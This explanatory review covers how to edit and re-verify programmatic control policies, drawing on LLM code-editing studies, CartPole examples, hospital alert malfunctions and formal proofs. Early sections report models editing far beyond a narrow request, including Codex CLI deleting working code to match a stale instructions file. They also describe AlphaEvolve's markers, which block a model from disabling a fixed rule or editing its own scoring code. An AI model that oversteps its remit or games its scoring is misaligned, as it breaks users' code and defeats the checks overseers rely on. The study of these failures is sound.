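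Other systems take corrections while a robot is working. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026), a person can stop the robot at any time and explain its mistake. A language model rewrites the explanation in more general terms and stores it with the action and objects involved, so the robot can use it in similar situations. This saves people from repeating themselves, but the robot might apply a correction meant for one fragile cup to every cup. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) notes that code-writing systems are more often designed for robots that work alone, so they don't allow corrections while the robot is running.

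### Marking which code may change

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a more controlled way to share a program with a language model. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves code over many rounds. It stores earlier programs with their scores, shows the model some of them and asks for a better version. The user puts markers around the code that may change. With the car-following rule from earlier, a file could look like this:

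```
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def learned_policy(state):
    ...                             # the model may rewrite this
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

def act(state):
    if state.gap < 10:  return -3   # the expert's rule stays fixed
    return learned_policy(state)
```

The order matters because in Python a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name. If `act` came before the block, the model could write a second `act` inside the block and disable the expert's rule without editing it.

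Within the block, the model normally quotes the exact passage to replace and supplies the new text. Everything else stays the same, character for character. For very short programs, the user can let the model rewrite the whole block instead.

A tutorial from Google Cloud puts the scoring code outside the markers too, so the model can't raise a program's score by editing that code. The tutorial's example task is packing circles into a square, and a program that lets circles overlap scores minus infinity. An expert could give the same score to a program that breaks a safety rule, but this works only if the scoring runs include a situation where the program breaks it.

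The placement of the markers determines which improvements are possible. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* advises users to put firm requirements in fixed code, but warns that a very small editable block leaves little to discover. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes a setting that lets the model see the fixed code around the block. This is useful for a policy because the model can consider the expert's rule.

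One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps run Google's data centres. When a computing job arrives, the program scores each machine that could take it, and the scheduler favours the highest score:

```
cpu = cpu_needed / cpu_free
mem = memory_needed / memory_free
score = -(cpu + mem + mem/cpu + cpu/mem)
```

A job that would use half of a machine's free processor capacity and half of its free memory scores −3, while one that would use 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory scores −5.25. The rule therefore avoids filling a machine's memory while its processor is unused. According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. They preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can read, debug and predict it. A bad score could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine that can't run it, because the fixed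 scheduler has already ruled those machines out.

### Lines nobody asked the model to touch

Without such markers, a model that receives a narrow request may rewrite much more. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this by putting one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions. Because they made the bugs themselves, they knew the smallest repair, which was a single token (a name, number or symbol) in half the cases. They calculated:

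```
excess = distance(model's version, faulty version)
         - distance(smallest repair, faulty version)
```

The distance between two versions of a function is the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If a 100-token function has one wrong symbol and the model changes 20 tokens to fix it, the distance is 0.20 instead of the 0.01 needed, an excess of 0.19. The leading models averaged an excess of 0.195 on repairs that passed the tests. In an extreme case, GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line bug by deleting five lines and adding 60.

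Repairs of wrong comparisons, such as `<` in place of `>`, had an excess of 0.21. This is worrying because programmatic policies consist largely of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also classified 530 of the most excessive repairs. About 64% added extra checks or fallbacks, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. In a policy, an extra check with its own `return` can act as an override rule that nobody requested.

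Asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. This instruction is easy to add, but two thirds of the excess remained.

The same kind of request was less reliable in *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026). Five models made real changes to functions written in Rust, and asking for the smallest possible edit didn't consistently shrink their edits. The tasks may explain the difference, since the smallest edit is obvious for a one-symbol bug but often isn't for a new feature.

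Zhong and colleagues also had each model edit code written by the others. Four of the five tended to change other models' code more than their own, in 14 of 16 pairings, although only seven differences were statistically significant. One model renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` for no reason related to the task. An expert's hand edit is also code in someone else's style, so models may be similarly prone to changing it, though the experiment didn't include code written by people.

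Out-of-date instructions can do more damage. Many software projects include a file that tells coding agents how the code should look. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), this file contradicted working code. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote the code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. After a sentence was added that led agents to follow the existing code, Codex CLI didn't rewrite the code to match the file in any run. Anthropic's Claude Code never did so, with or without the sentence. An expert who edits a policy should also update its written description, or an agent may treat the edit as a mistake and undo it.

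Training can reduce excessive editing or increase it. In *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), rewarding a model only for correct repairs made its edits grow during training. Zhu and colleagues also penalised unnecessary changes, which cut a small model's excess to 0.05 on kinds of bug it hadn't trained on. These measurements come from general software rather than policies, and the models tested now have successors, though newer models in Zhu and colleagues' comparison didn't always make fewer unnecessary changes than the ones they replaced.

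### Reading the change or reading the program

A *diff* is a list of the lines that differ between two versions of a program. For the Pong revision it would be:

```
- target_y  = ball.y
+ target_y  = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
- tolerance = 8
+ tolerance = 4
```

An ordinary program computes the diff, so it includes every changed line, whether or not the model mentions it. The model's own description of its changes is less reliable. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), the model must put markers around each region it changes and name the idea behind the change. Those labels help explain a diff, but a reviewer who relied on them alone would miss any change the model did not label.

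Small diffs are easier to review. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs. In about 95% of the pairs with a clear verdict, most of the developers found the repair with less unnecessary change easier to review. The developers compared one patch with another, so this doesn't show whether someone who reads only a diff catches as many problems as someone who reads the whole program.

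A diff saves the most work when the reviewer already knows the program and the change is local. It saves almost none when the model regenerates the whole program, as InterPReT does after each instruction, because nearly every line may be new. A reviewer can also have a computer reject any diff that changes lines outside the request, and read only the diffs that pass.

Even when a diff is short, a reader may need to look at code outside it to understand the revision. In the Pong program, the lines that move the paddle are unchanged, but they now send it somewhere else because the revision changed the meaning of `target_y`. A diff also leaves out existing lines that no longer run because the revision added a `return` above them.

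## How can a sensible hand edit produce behaviour nobody has checked?

The five-line CartPole program has nothing to keep the cart on its track, so an editor might add a rule at the top:

```
if cart_position > 2.0:  return LEFT     # added by hand
...                                      # the learned program, unchanged
```

In the standard version of the game, which Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents, an attempt ends when the cart is more than 2.4 metres from the centre or the pole tips more than 12 degrees. The rule looks harmless because it starts pushing the cart back 0.4 metres before the distance limit.

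### One sensible line drops the pole

Suppose the cart is at 2.05 metres and moving right at 0.5 metres per second, while the pole leans right by 0.05 radians (about three degrees) and isn't rotating. The figures that follow are an original calculation, not a published result. They use the standard constants, as OCaml's *package fehu* lists them: a push F of 10 newtons, a cart of mass M = 1.0 kg, a pole of mass m = 0.1 kg and half-length L = 0.5 m, and time steps of 0.02 seconds. With θ for the pole's angle, ω for its angular velocity and g for gravity (9.8), the equations of motion are:

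```
p                    =  (F + m*L*ω²*sin θ) / (M + m)
pole's acceleration  =  (g*sin θ − p*cos θ) / (L*(4/3 − m*cos²θ/(M + m)))
cart's acceleration  =  p − m*L*(pole's acceleration)*cos θ / (M + m)
```

The rule pushes left, so F = −10 and p = −10/1.1 = −9.09. In the first step, the pole's acceleration is

```
(9.8*0.0500 + 9.09*0.9988) / (0.5*(1.3333 − 0.0907))  =  9.57 / 0.6213  =  15.4 rad/s²
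```

The simulator then adds 0.02 times each velocity to the matching position or angle, and 0.02 times each acceleration to the matching velocity. (This is Euler's method, which MTEnv, another copy of the game, also uses.) Repeating the calculation gives:

| After step | Cart position (m) | Cart velocity (m/s) | Pole angle (rad) | Pole angle (degrees) | Angular velocity (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
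| Start | 2.050 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 2.9 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.060 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2.066 | 0.11 | 0.056 | 3.2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2.068 | −0.09 | 0.068 | 3.9 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2.067 | −0.28 | 0.087 | 5.0 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 2.061 | −0.48 | 0.112 | 6.4 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 2.051 | −0.68 | 0.143 | 8.2 | 1.88 |
| 7 | 2.038 | −0.87 | 0.181 | 10.3 | 2.22 |
| 8 | 2.020 | −1.07 | 0.225 | 12.9 | 2.56 |

The pole passes the 12-degree limit at the eighth step, 0.16 seconds after the start. The cart is still beyond 2.0 metres, so every action has come from the rule. The rule does turn the cart around, but this pulls the bottom of the pole out from under the top.

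This position is hard to recover from, even without the edit. Without the added rule, the five-line program would keep the pole up for longer, but the cart would run off the track after about 29 steps. The one-line program from Hu and colleagues would push right seven times, tip the pole too far to the left and drop it at step 12. A better controller could still save the attempt by pushing right six times to tip the pole to the left, then pushing mostly left to stop the cart short of 2.4 metres. Few editors would guess that the right way to bring the cart back starts with pushing it further out.

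### Branches that stop running

Like the Seaquest rule, the new CartPole rule stops every line below it from running whenever its condition holds. The learned lines for catching a pole that leans right are still in the program, but they can't run while the cart is past 2.0 metres. The editor wanted to control the cart's position, but the new rule also determines what happens to the pole.

The order of the lines in a short program is easy to see, but some rule-based programs have no fixed order, and a new rule can disable others elsewhere in the program. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a program that turned astronomers' observing requests into settings for the telescope's schedulers. Its rules shared information through a common list of facts. In such a program, if one rule adds a fact that two others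 need before they can run, a new rule that deletes the fact can stop both of them, even though nobody has edited them.

Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed drawing a map with an arrow from each rule to every rule it might affect. A program with n rules can have up to n² arrows, and the share of these that exist indicates how far an edit could spread. The team had worked out the method but not yet built the tool. Most of the decision trees and if-then policies described so far avoid this problem because they keep no facts from one step to the next, but policies that store variables between steps are exposed to it.

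### States the old program never reached

An edit also changes which states the program reaches next. Suppose the cart is at 2.01 metres, moving right at 0.1 metres per second, with the pole upright and still. By the same calculation, the added rule pushes left four times and brings the cart back to 1.99 metres, where the learned lines take over again. By then the pole is tipping right at about 1.2 radians per second. The learned lines may catch the pole, but nobody fitted them to such states. VIPER and DAgger collect states that the oracle and the unedited program reach, neither of which has the new rule.

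In 2010, Ross and Bagnell analysed how much an imitator loses by straying into unfamiliar states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and is lost for the rest of an attempt of H steps once it has made one. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and it spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives:

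```
expected loss  =  sum over t from 1 to H of  ε * (1−ε)^(t−1) * (H − t + 1)
               ≈  ε * H² / 2        when ε*H is small
```

If an imitator makes one mistake in 10,000 steps and each attempt lasts 500 steps, it loses about 12 steps per attempt on average. Doubling the length of the attempt roughly quadruples the loss, to about 48 steps. An imitator that recovered from each mistake immediately would lose only 0.05 steps in the shorter attempt and 0.1 in the longer one.

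*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also proves that, without further assumptions, no imitation algorithm can avoid this growth on every task, even if it can query the expert during training, as DAgger does. This is a worst-case result, and *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) lists several algorithms that aim to do better.

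An editor makes a hand edit on purpose, and the edit acts the same way each time its condition holds, so we can't use the theorem on copying errors to calculate how much it will harm performance. But the reasoning behind the theorem still applies. The harm depends on whether the rest of the program can get back to familiar states, so a new rule may be harmful even if it fires only once in 10,000 steps.

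### Inputs that mean something else

A correct rule can still do the wrong thing if one of its inputs is wrong. If another version of CartPole measured position in centimetres, `cart_position > 2.0` would hold over almost the whole right half of the track, and a reader who didn't know the unit wouldn't notice the problem.

Medicine has real examples in *clinical decision support*, software that hospitals use to alert doctors to problems such as a missing test or a dangerous combination of drugs. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults that involved how a patient takes a drug. Many of the software's rules refer to a list of routes, such as by mouth or by injection. A common fault was to include routes by which the drug doesn't spread through the body, so a rule meant for tablets could also fire for eye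 drops.

### Scores and proofs for the old program

An editor who checked only the cart's position would judge the CartPole edit a success, because the cart turns around within three steps, but one who checked the pole would judge it a failure. It is also unclear whether the Seaquest edit works, since nobody published its effect on the score.

An ordinary test might not catch the CartPole fault either. In Gymnasium's version, every attempt starts with all four inputs within 0.05 of zero, and the program from Hu and colleagues keeps the cart near the middle. If an editor put the new rule on top of that program, it would probably still score 500 whether or not the rule was sound, because the rule would never fire.

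A mathematical proof is stronger than a test, but it too applies only to the program it was written for. Suppose a proof shows that the unedited program keeps the pole within 12 degrees of vertical when it starts from any state in a certain set. If any path from those states takes the cart past 2.0 metres, the edited program chooses its actions differently there, and the proof no longer applies.

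### Alerts that went missing in a hospital

Deployed rule systems provide evidence of how long such faults can last. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. To estimate the damage, they modelled how often each alert should have fired, based on the date and whether it was a weekday, and compared this with how often it was recorded as firing.

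| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two conditions to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | A software upgrade tidied up shared code | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
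| Drugs to prevent clots in patients with heart disease | A drug-classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

(These figures count alerts, not patients. The same alert can fire several times in one visit, and the study didn't measure harm to patients.)

Only the lead-test fault came from an edit to the rule itself. Someone added conditions on the child's gender and smoking status but left out the values to match, so both conditions were always false and the alert never fired. Alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to change a different rule and opened this one by mistake. If so, any testing would have covered the intended rule. The hospital had no routine for checking that other rules still worked.

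Staff were supposed to record every change in a separate log, which showed none for this rule since 2006. The software also kept an automatic log, but a bug made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of changes. To find out what had happened, the researchers had to get old backup tapes restored and compare the versions. Somebody had removed the two conditions in 2011, again without recording it.

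The amiodarone fault arose when the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099 and the rule, though otherwise correct, still checked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, and the alert applied only after a year of treatment, so nothing seemed different at first. The number of alerts then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance while demonstrating the alert to others, and the hospital fixed it the next day.

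Extra alerts were much easier to notice than missing ones. After the upgrade, a healthy two-month-old boy's record showed alerts for mammograms and cholesterol tests, and users complained immediately. They also reported the blood-clot alerts almost at once, although it took weeks to find the cause. Nobody seems to have complained about the lead-test alerts that never appeared. People may likewise fail to notice when a policy stops doing something useful.

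Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's computer systems. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Twelve reported that somebody had accidentally switched a rule on or off. Users' reports had revealed faults at 24 of the sites, and ongoing testing had revealed them at nine. No respondent was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

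The researchers recruited respondents through a mailing list, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, so 27 out of 29 is not a reliable estimate for hospitals in general. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, so the problem isn't limited to Boston. In 2025, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* still listed faulty logic among the causes of malfunctions, along with conflicts between alerts that have the same trigger.

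### XCON, a program with thousands of rules

The lead-test edit was an accident, so XCON, first known as R1, is better evidence about deliberate edits. XCON was an *expert system*, a program built from specialists' knowledge. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it from 1980 to check customers' computer orders and work out how the parts fitted together.

*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes the program's early history. In late 1979, six experts examined its output for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC expected it would soon get at least 90% of orders right. But from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Around a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings, and about two fifths involved wrong or missing rules, which works out at roughly 16% of all orders.

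McDermott's explanation is that the 50 orders were a tiny fraction of what customers could ask for. Another reason may be that the test covered an old version of the program. Between the test and the reports, McDermott's team had rewritten the program in a newer language and cut it from 750 rules to about 500, because piecemeal additions had made it convoluted.

However, McDermott also reports that two large extensions required almost no changes to existing rules. One of them, a later addition, let DEC tailor computers to a customer's special needs. It took about 100 rules, which fired when a special request applied and then returned control to the normal rules, much like override rules.

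Compton, Ramadan and colleagues are gloomier about expert systems in general. In *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* (1998), they write that adding a rule was easy but "invariably affected the prior performance of the system". This is compatible with McDermott's account, which describes changes to the text of the old rules rather than changes in behaviour. An editor can leave every old line alone and still change what the program does. Compton and colleagues' method attaches each correction to the point where the program went wrong, so the correction can fire only in that context.

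XCON kept growing. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) reports that DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university that built the program, before they could maintain it themselves, by which time it had about 1,000 rules. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives a count of about 3,500 rules. About half of the added rules refined existing knowledge, and the rest covered new kinds of computer or new tasks. Sometimes the staff had to redesign a set of rules because of how it interacted with earlier ones. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives a count of 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC designed a new rule language for its successor.

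XCON was nevertheless a success. Bobrow and colleagues report that it handled over 97% of orders for the VAX-11 range, and they considered its high maintenance cost well worth paying. Much of that cost came from changes to DEC's products rather than from bad edits. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports nearly the same rate of change in some of AT&T's telephone equipment. XCON's history shows that thousands of readable rules can be hard to edit safely, but it doesn't show how often an edit did harm.

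### From hand-written rules to learned programs

People wrote all of these rules by hand, so the comparison with learned programs is indirect. In some ways, learned programs should be easier to edit. INTERPRETER's Pong program has six tests, whereas the hospital had 201 active alerts and XCON had thousands of rules. Learned policies also usually come with a simulator and a reward, so an editor can do thousands of trial runs in an afternoon, while the hospital had to find its faults in real patients' records.

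Other differences make learned programs riskier. A hospital rule has an author and usually a medical reason that someone else can look up, but nobody chose the Pong program's cutoff of 0.25 for a reason, so an editor has no one to ask what would break if it changed. A doctor can also ignore an alert, whereas a policy's action leads directly to the next state, where the program has to act again, so one bad decision can cause another.

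The problem of faulty inputs carries over most directly. An Atari program that reads positions from the game's memory depends on those addresses, just as the thyroid alert depended on code 40. If the addresses change, the program's text will look as correct as before.

### Would retraining a network be safer?

A defender of hand edits would be mostly right to reply that a neural network has all the same problems after retraining, and that they are harder to see. A retrained network also reaches new states, depends on its inputs, and can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Any proof about the old weights no longer applies. A network can also lose a skill without an override rule, as Wołczyk and colleagues found with NetHack.

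But retraining has a safeguard that a hand edit lacks. Reinforcement learning runs the changed policy, so the learner experiences the states that the change leads to. If training included starts near the end of the CartPole track, a network that always pushed left there would keep dropping the pole and losing reward, and training would tend to correct it. An editor who adds a line and saves the file gets no such correction. The safeguard works only in states that training reaches, though. If a network begins from the standard starts and balances near the middle, training won't test what it does at 2.05 metres, just as the editor didn't.

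The claim about visibility also needs qualifying, because the lead-test rule stayed broken for 850 days even though anyone with access could have read it. The thyroid rule's text was fine, so reading it would not have been enough to find the fault, which lay in a code assigned elsewhere. Readable rules helped more once somebody suspected a problem. The two stray conditions were visible on the restored tapes, and removing them fixed the problem completely. Comparing two versions of a network would have shown thousands of changed weights without indicating which ones mattered.

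Separate rules also let people count how often each one fires. When Wright and colleagues plotted the daily count for every alert, the lead-test fault stood out immediately. A network has no separate rules to count, only its overall mix of actions. The roughly 208 lead-test alerts missing each day would have been almost impossible to spot in a combined total, because the hospital's alerts together should have fired about 380,000 times during the few days of the upgrade fault.

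## How can an edited program be checked again?

An editor who has changed one line needn't treat the whole program as new, but does need to find out where the change matters. One workable order is:

1. Write down the specification, including the states the program may start from and what the edit is meant to achieve.
2. Work out the edit's firing region, and the part of it where the new action differs from the old one.
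3. Find which states the edited program can now reach.
4. Prove that the specification holds there, or test it where a proof is out of reach.
5. Keep a fallback, such as the old program or a shield, for the states that remain.

The CartPole rule that pushes left whenever the cart is past 2.0 metres fails at step 4. Suppose the specification covers starts up to 2.05 metres from the centre, with the cart moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second and the pole still and within 0.05 radians of vertical. From any of these starts, the pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 metres of the centre for at least 20 steps.

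The rule is at the top of the program, so its firing region is simply its condition. (For a rule further down, the editor would also have to rule out every test above it that returns an action.) But the learned lines already push left in some of those states. The edit changes the action only here:

```
cart_position > 2.0  and  ( pole_angle > 0.05  or
                            (pole_angle >= -0.05 and pole_speed > 0) )
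```

In all of these states the pole is leaning right or tipping right, which is when a push to the left is most dangerous.

The edit also makes step 3 harder, because a check on the pole can no longer ignore the cart's position and velocity, two of the four inputs. The pole's equation of motion contains neither, and the five-line program reads neither, so before the edit the pole behaved the same way anywhere on the track.

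For step 4, the editor can ask a solver for a start that the edit made worse:

```
find a permitted start such that
    the new program breaks a limit within 20 steps
    and the old program keeps both limits for the same 20 steps

answer:  cart_position = 2.05   cart_speed = 0.5
         pole_angle    = 0.05   pole_speed = 0
```

This is the start from the earlier hand calculation, where the new program drops the pole at step 8. A solver might return a different start. Without the line about the old program, the solver might return a start that the old program couldn't handle either. Other fields compare versions in a similar way. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) describes Margrave, a tool that checks the effects of changing the rules about who may open which files.

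An editor might respond by narrowing the rule to `cart_position > 2.0 and pole_angle < -0.05`. The query then has no answer, because the learned lines already push left in those states. The edit is now safe but has no effect, and the cart still runs off the track after about 29 steps from the same start. A specification that covered 100 steps would have revealed this failure.

### Turning a tree into a question for a solver

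A solver needs a formula that describes every possible run. Each path through a tree becomes one line of comparisons, and the edited CartPole program becomes:

```
   (x >  2.0                                        and action = LEFT )
or (x <= 2.0 and angle >  0.05                      and action = RIGHT)
or (x <= 2.0 and angle < -0.05                      and action = LEFT )
or (x <= 2.0 and -0.05 <= angle <= 0.05 and spin > 0  and action = RIGHT)
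or (x <= 2.0 and -0.05 <= angle <= 0.05 and spin <= 0 and action = LEFT )
```

The editor added one line, but every learned line now has the extra condition `x <= 2.0`. A question about 20 steps contains 20 copies of this block, linked by the equations of motion. Many solvers handle the sines and cosines in those equations badly, so people often replace them with straight-line approximations. For small angles, the pole's acceleration is about 15.8 times its angle, minus 14.6 for a push to the right or plus 14.6 for a push to the left. In the example, this approximation also puts the pole at 0.225 radians after eight steps.

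Bastani and colleagues used a solver called Z3 to answer questions of this kind. Their simplified Pong has a wall in place of the opponent, and the extracted tree had 31 nodes. They wanted to prove that the paddle never misses, even if the game goes on forever. To reduce this to a finite problem, they proved that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. This is enough time for a trip down and back, because the screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step. The same argument applies each time the ball returns, so it covers the endless game.

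The tree had played perfectly in tests, but in the counterexample the ball was near the edge of the screen, and the paddle could miss it because the paddle was moving back and forth. Bastani and colleagues tried adding a node to the tree and, separately, making the paddle slightly longer. They reran the whole check after each repair and proved that no counterexample remained. Every run took less than five seconds, so an editor has no reason to reuse an old proof for a program this small.

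They also proved, in 1.5 seconds, that a three-node CartPole tree keeps the pole up, but only for ten steps and with linear equations. In ten steps, which last a fifth of a second, a cart starting near the middle can travel about a quarter of a metre. It can't reach the faulty rule at 2.0 metres, so a ten-step proof from the standard starts would succeed with or without that rule.

Longer proofs are possible. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, follow whole boxes of states forward instead of single states. Suppose the cart is between 1.98 and 2.02 metres, moving right at 0.4 to 0.5 metres per second, and the pole is upright but tipping right at 0.1 radians per second. The hand-written rule cuts this box in two:

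| Piece of the box | Action | Position after one step (m) | Cart velocity (m/s) | Pole's angular velocity (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.00 m | RIGHT | 1.988 to 2.010 | 0.60 to 0.70 | −0.19 |
| Above 2.00 m | LEFT | 2.008 to 2.030 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.39 |

The first piece still straddles 2.00, so the next step cuts it again. The number of boxes can grow until the computer runs out of memory, and each test an editor adds is another place to cut. The boxes also become slightly too large. The first now includes a cart at 2.010 metres moving at 0.60, although only a cart moving at 0.70 could have got that far. The program is proved safe for that many steps if every box stays within the limits, but if a box crosses a limit, the program may be unsafe or the box may just be too big.

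König and colleagues checked six CartPole policies that scored at least 490 out of 500 in selection tests. They could prove all six safe for ten steps but none for 200, and one for only 27. For two of the six, they found actual failures before step 200. One of these policies failed from 12 of 100 million random starts.

In one experiment, researchers retrained tree policies from states that lead to failures, and accepted a revision only if the proof covered at least as many steps as before. The average proof grew from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423. On a version of MountainCar, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof covering all 200 steps from every permitted start. The same checks would work after a hand edit, though nobody in that experiment edited a tree by hand.

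### Proofs with no time limit

Following states step by step covers only a fixed number of steps. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for an *inductive invariant*, a set of safe states that the program can never leave. They describe the set with a formula E, which is zero or negative inside it. With s′ for the state that follows s, E must meet three conditions:

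```
safe:       E(s) > 0              for every unsafe state s
start:      E(s) <= 0             for every permitted start s
induction:  E(s') - E(s) <= 0     for every step the program can take
```

The program starts where E is at most zero, and E never rises, so the program never reaches an unsafe state.

One of their examples is a pendulum that has to stay upright. The computer copied a neural network into the program `return -12.05*angle - 5.87*speed` and then found an invariant for it. In harder cases, no single formula could be proved safe from every start. The computer then picked one start and kept halving the region around it until it found a program and an invariant for that region. It moved on to a start that the invariant didn't cover and repeated the process. The result is a program with one invariant per branch:

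```
if E1(s) <= 0:    return program_1(s)
elif E2(s) <= 0:  return program_2(s)
else:             abort
```

An editor who changes only `program_2` could use this structure to recheck just the steps taken in that branch, since the proof for the first branch still holds.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues used the proved program as a shield for the original network. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the program chooses the action. In their version of CartPole, the pole had to stay within 30 degrees and the cart within 0.3 metres of the centre. The network broke these limits 47 times in 1,000 simulated runs on its own but never with the shield, which overrode about one in 2,800 of the network's decisions.

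The proved program could have run alone, but it took 1,913 steps on average to settle into a steady state, compared with 681 for the shielded network. This slowness matters less to an editor if the program is only a fallback. The old program and its invariant can serve as a fallback for an edited program, taking over when the edit would lead outside the states covered by the old proof. But the fallback may also block the behaviour that the edit was supposed to add.

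### How much of an old proof survives

An invariant makes it fairly clear what an editor has to check again. The first two conditions don't involve the program, so an edit can't affect them. The editor has to recheck the third only for steps that the edit changed, and only from states inside the invariant.

A made-up system with one number shows how this works. Each step turns s into 0.9s + a, where a is the program's action. The program starts with s between −5 and 5, and any value beyond 10 in either direction is unsafe. The original program is a = −0.4s, which halves s at every step, and E(s) = s² − 25 meets all three conditions. Now consider two edits that apply only when s is above 4:

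```
edit 1:  a = 0         s' = 0.9s    E(s') - E(s) = -0.19s²    old proof holds
edit 2:  a = 0.2s      s' = 1.1s    E(s') - E(s) = +0.21s²    old proof fails
```

The editor checks only the values between 4 and 5. Edit 1 passes, so the old invariant also certifies the new program. Edit 2 can take s from 5 to 5.5, which is outside the invariant but still safe. In general, such a failure means that the editor needs a new proof, and the new program may or may not be safe. (Here it isn't, because s keeps growing.)

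Some or all of a step-by-step proof can also remain valid after an edit. If the edit doesn't change the action in any state in the old proof, the new program does exactly what the old one did there, and the whole proof still holds. If the first state where the action changes appears at step 60, the proof holds up to that point and the check can resume there.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to neural controllers. It uses a type of network that can be converted exactly into a circuit. The network divides the possible states into cells and takes one fixed action in each. The repair method changes the action in selected cells, leaves the others unchanged, and resumes the check from the earliest step that the change affects.

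The method also searches backwards from a failure for an earlier point to act. Someone editing a program by hand often needs to do the same. In CartPole, for example, an edit that acts only when the cart is leaving the track may be too late to save it.

In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep most of an old invariant when a new obstacle appears. They draw a box around the obstacle, find a new formula for the inside and keep the old one outside. They also have to check crossings between the two, because a policy could otherwise leave the box in a state where the old proof no longer holds. The method succeeded on all four test tasks with five new obstacles, while training a new policy and proof from scratch failed in most cases. Where retraining worked, the local repair was about 17 times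 faster on average. The repaired policies lost 16% of their reward. The same boundary check should also work for a hand edit that fires only in a small region, although Lv and colleagues didn't test one.

In larger programs, it is hard to keep track of what each proof depends on. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), on computer hardware design, describes a system that stores definitions, assumptions and proofs in a graph. After a change, the system rechecks whatever changed and everything that depends on it. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) gives an example from ordinary software, in which someone corrects one faulty condition in a sorting program. The checker reanalyzes that condition and the larger pieces of code that contain it, and reuses the rest of its earlier analysis.

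These savings are safe only if the record of dependencies is complete. A policy has dependencies that its text doesn't show, because each action affects the later states that other rules must handle, so two rules at opposite ends of a file can depend on each other even if they share no variables.

Another option is to prove in advance that a range of edits is safe. For neural networks, *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) computes a region of weights within which a property is guaranteed to hold, and *SafeAdapt* (2026) keeps later training inside such a region. For a readable program, one could similarly prove that any cutoff between, say, 1.8 and 2.2 is safe. An editor could then choose any value in that range without a new proof.

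Some changes void the whole proof even if the program stays the same. They include a different unit for an input, a longer delay between actions, a stricter safety limit and a change in the physical system. When Zhu, Magill and colleagues lengthened the CartPole pole by 0.15 metres, they had to produce a new program and invariant, which took 239 seconds. Training one of the networks they used in these tests took at least 1,500 seconds.

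### Testing what nobody can prove

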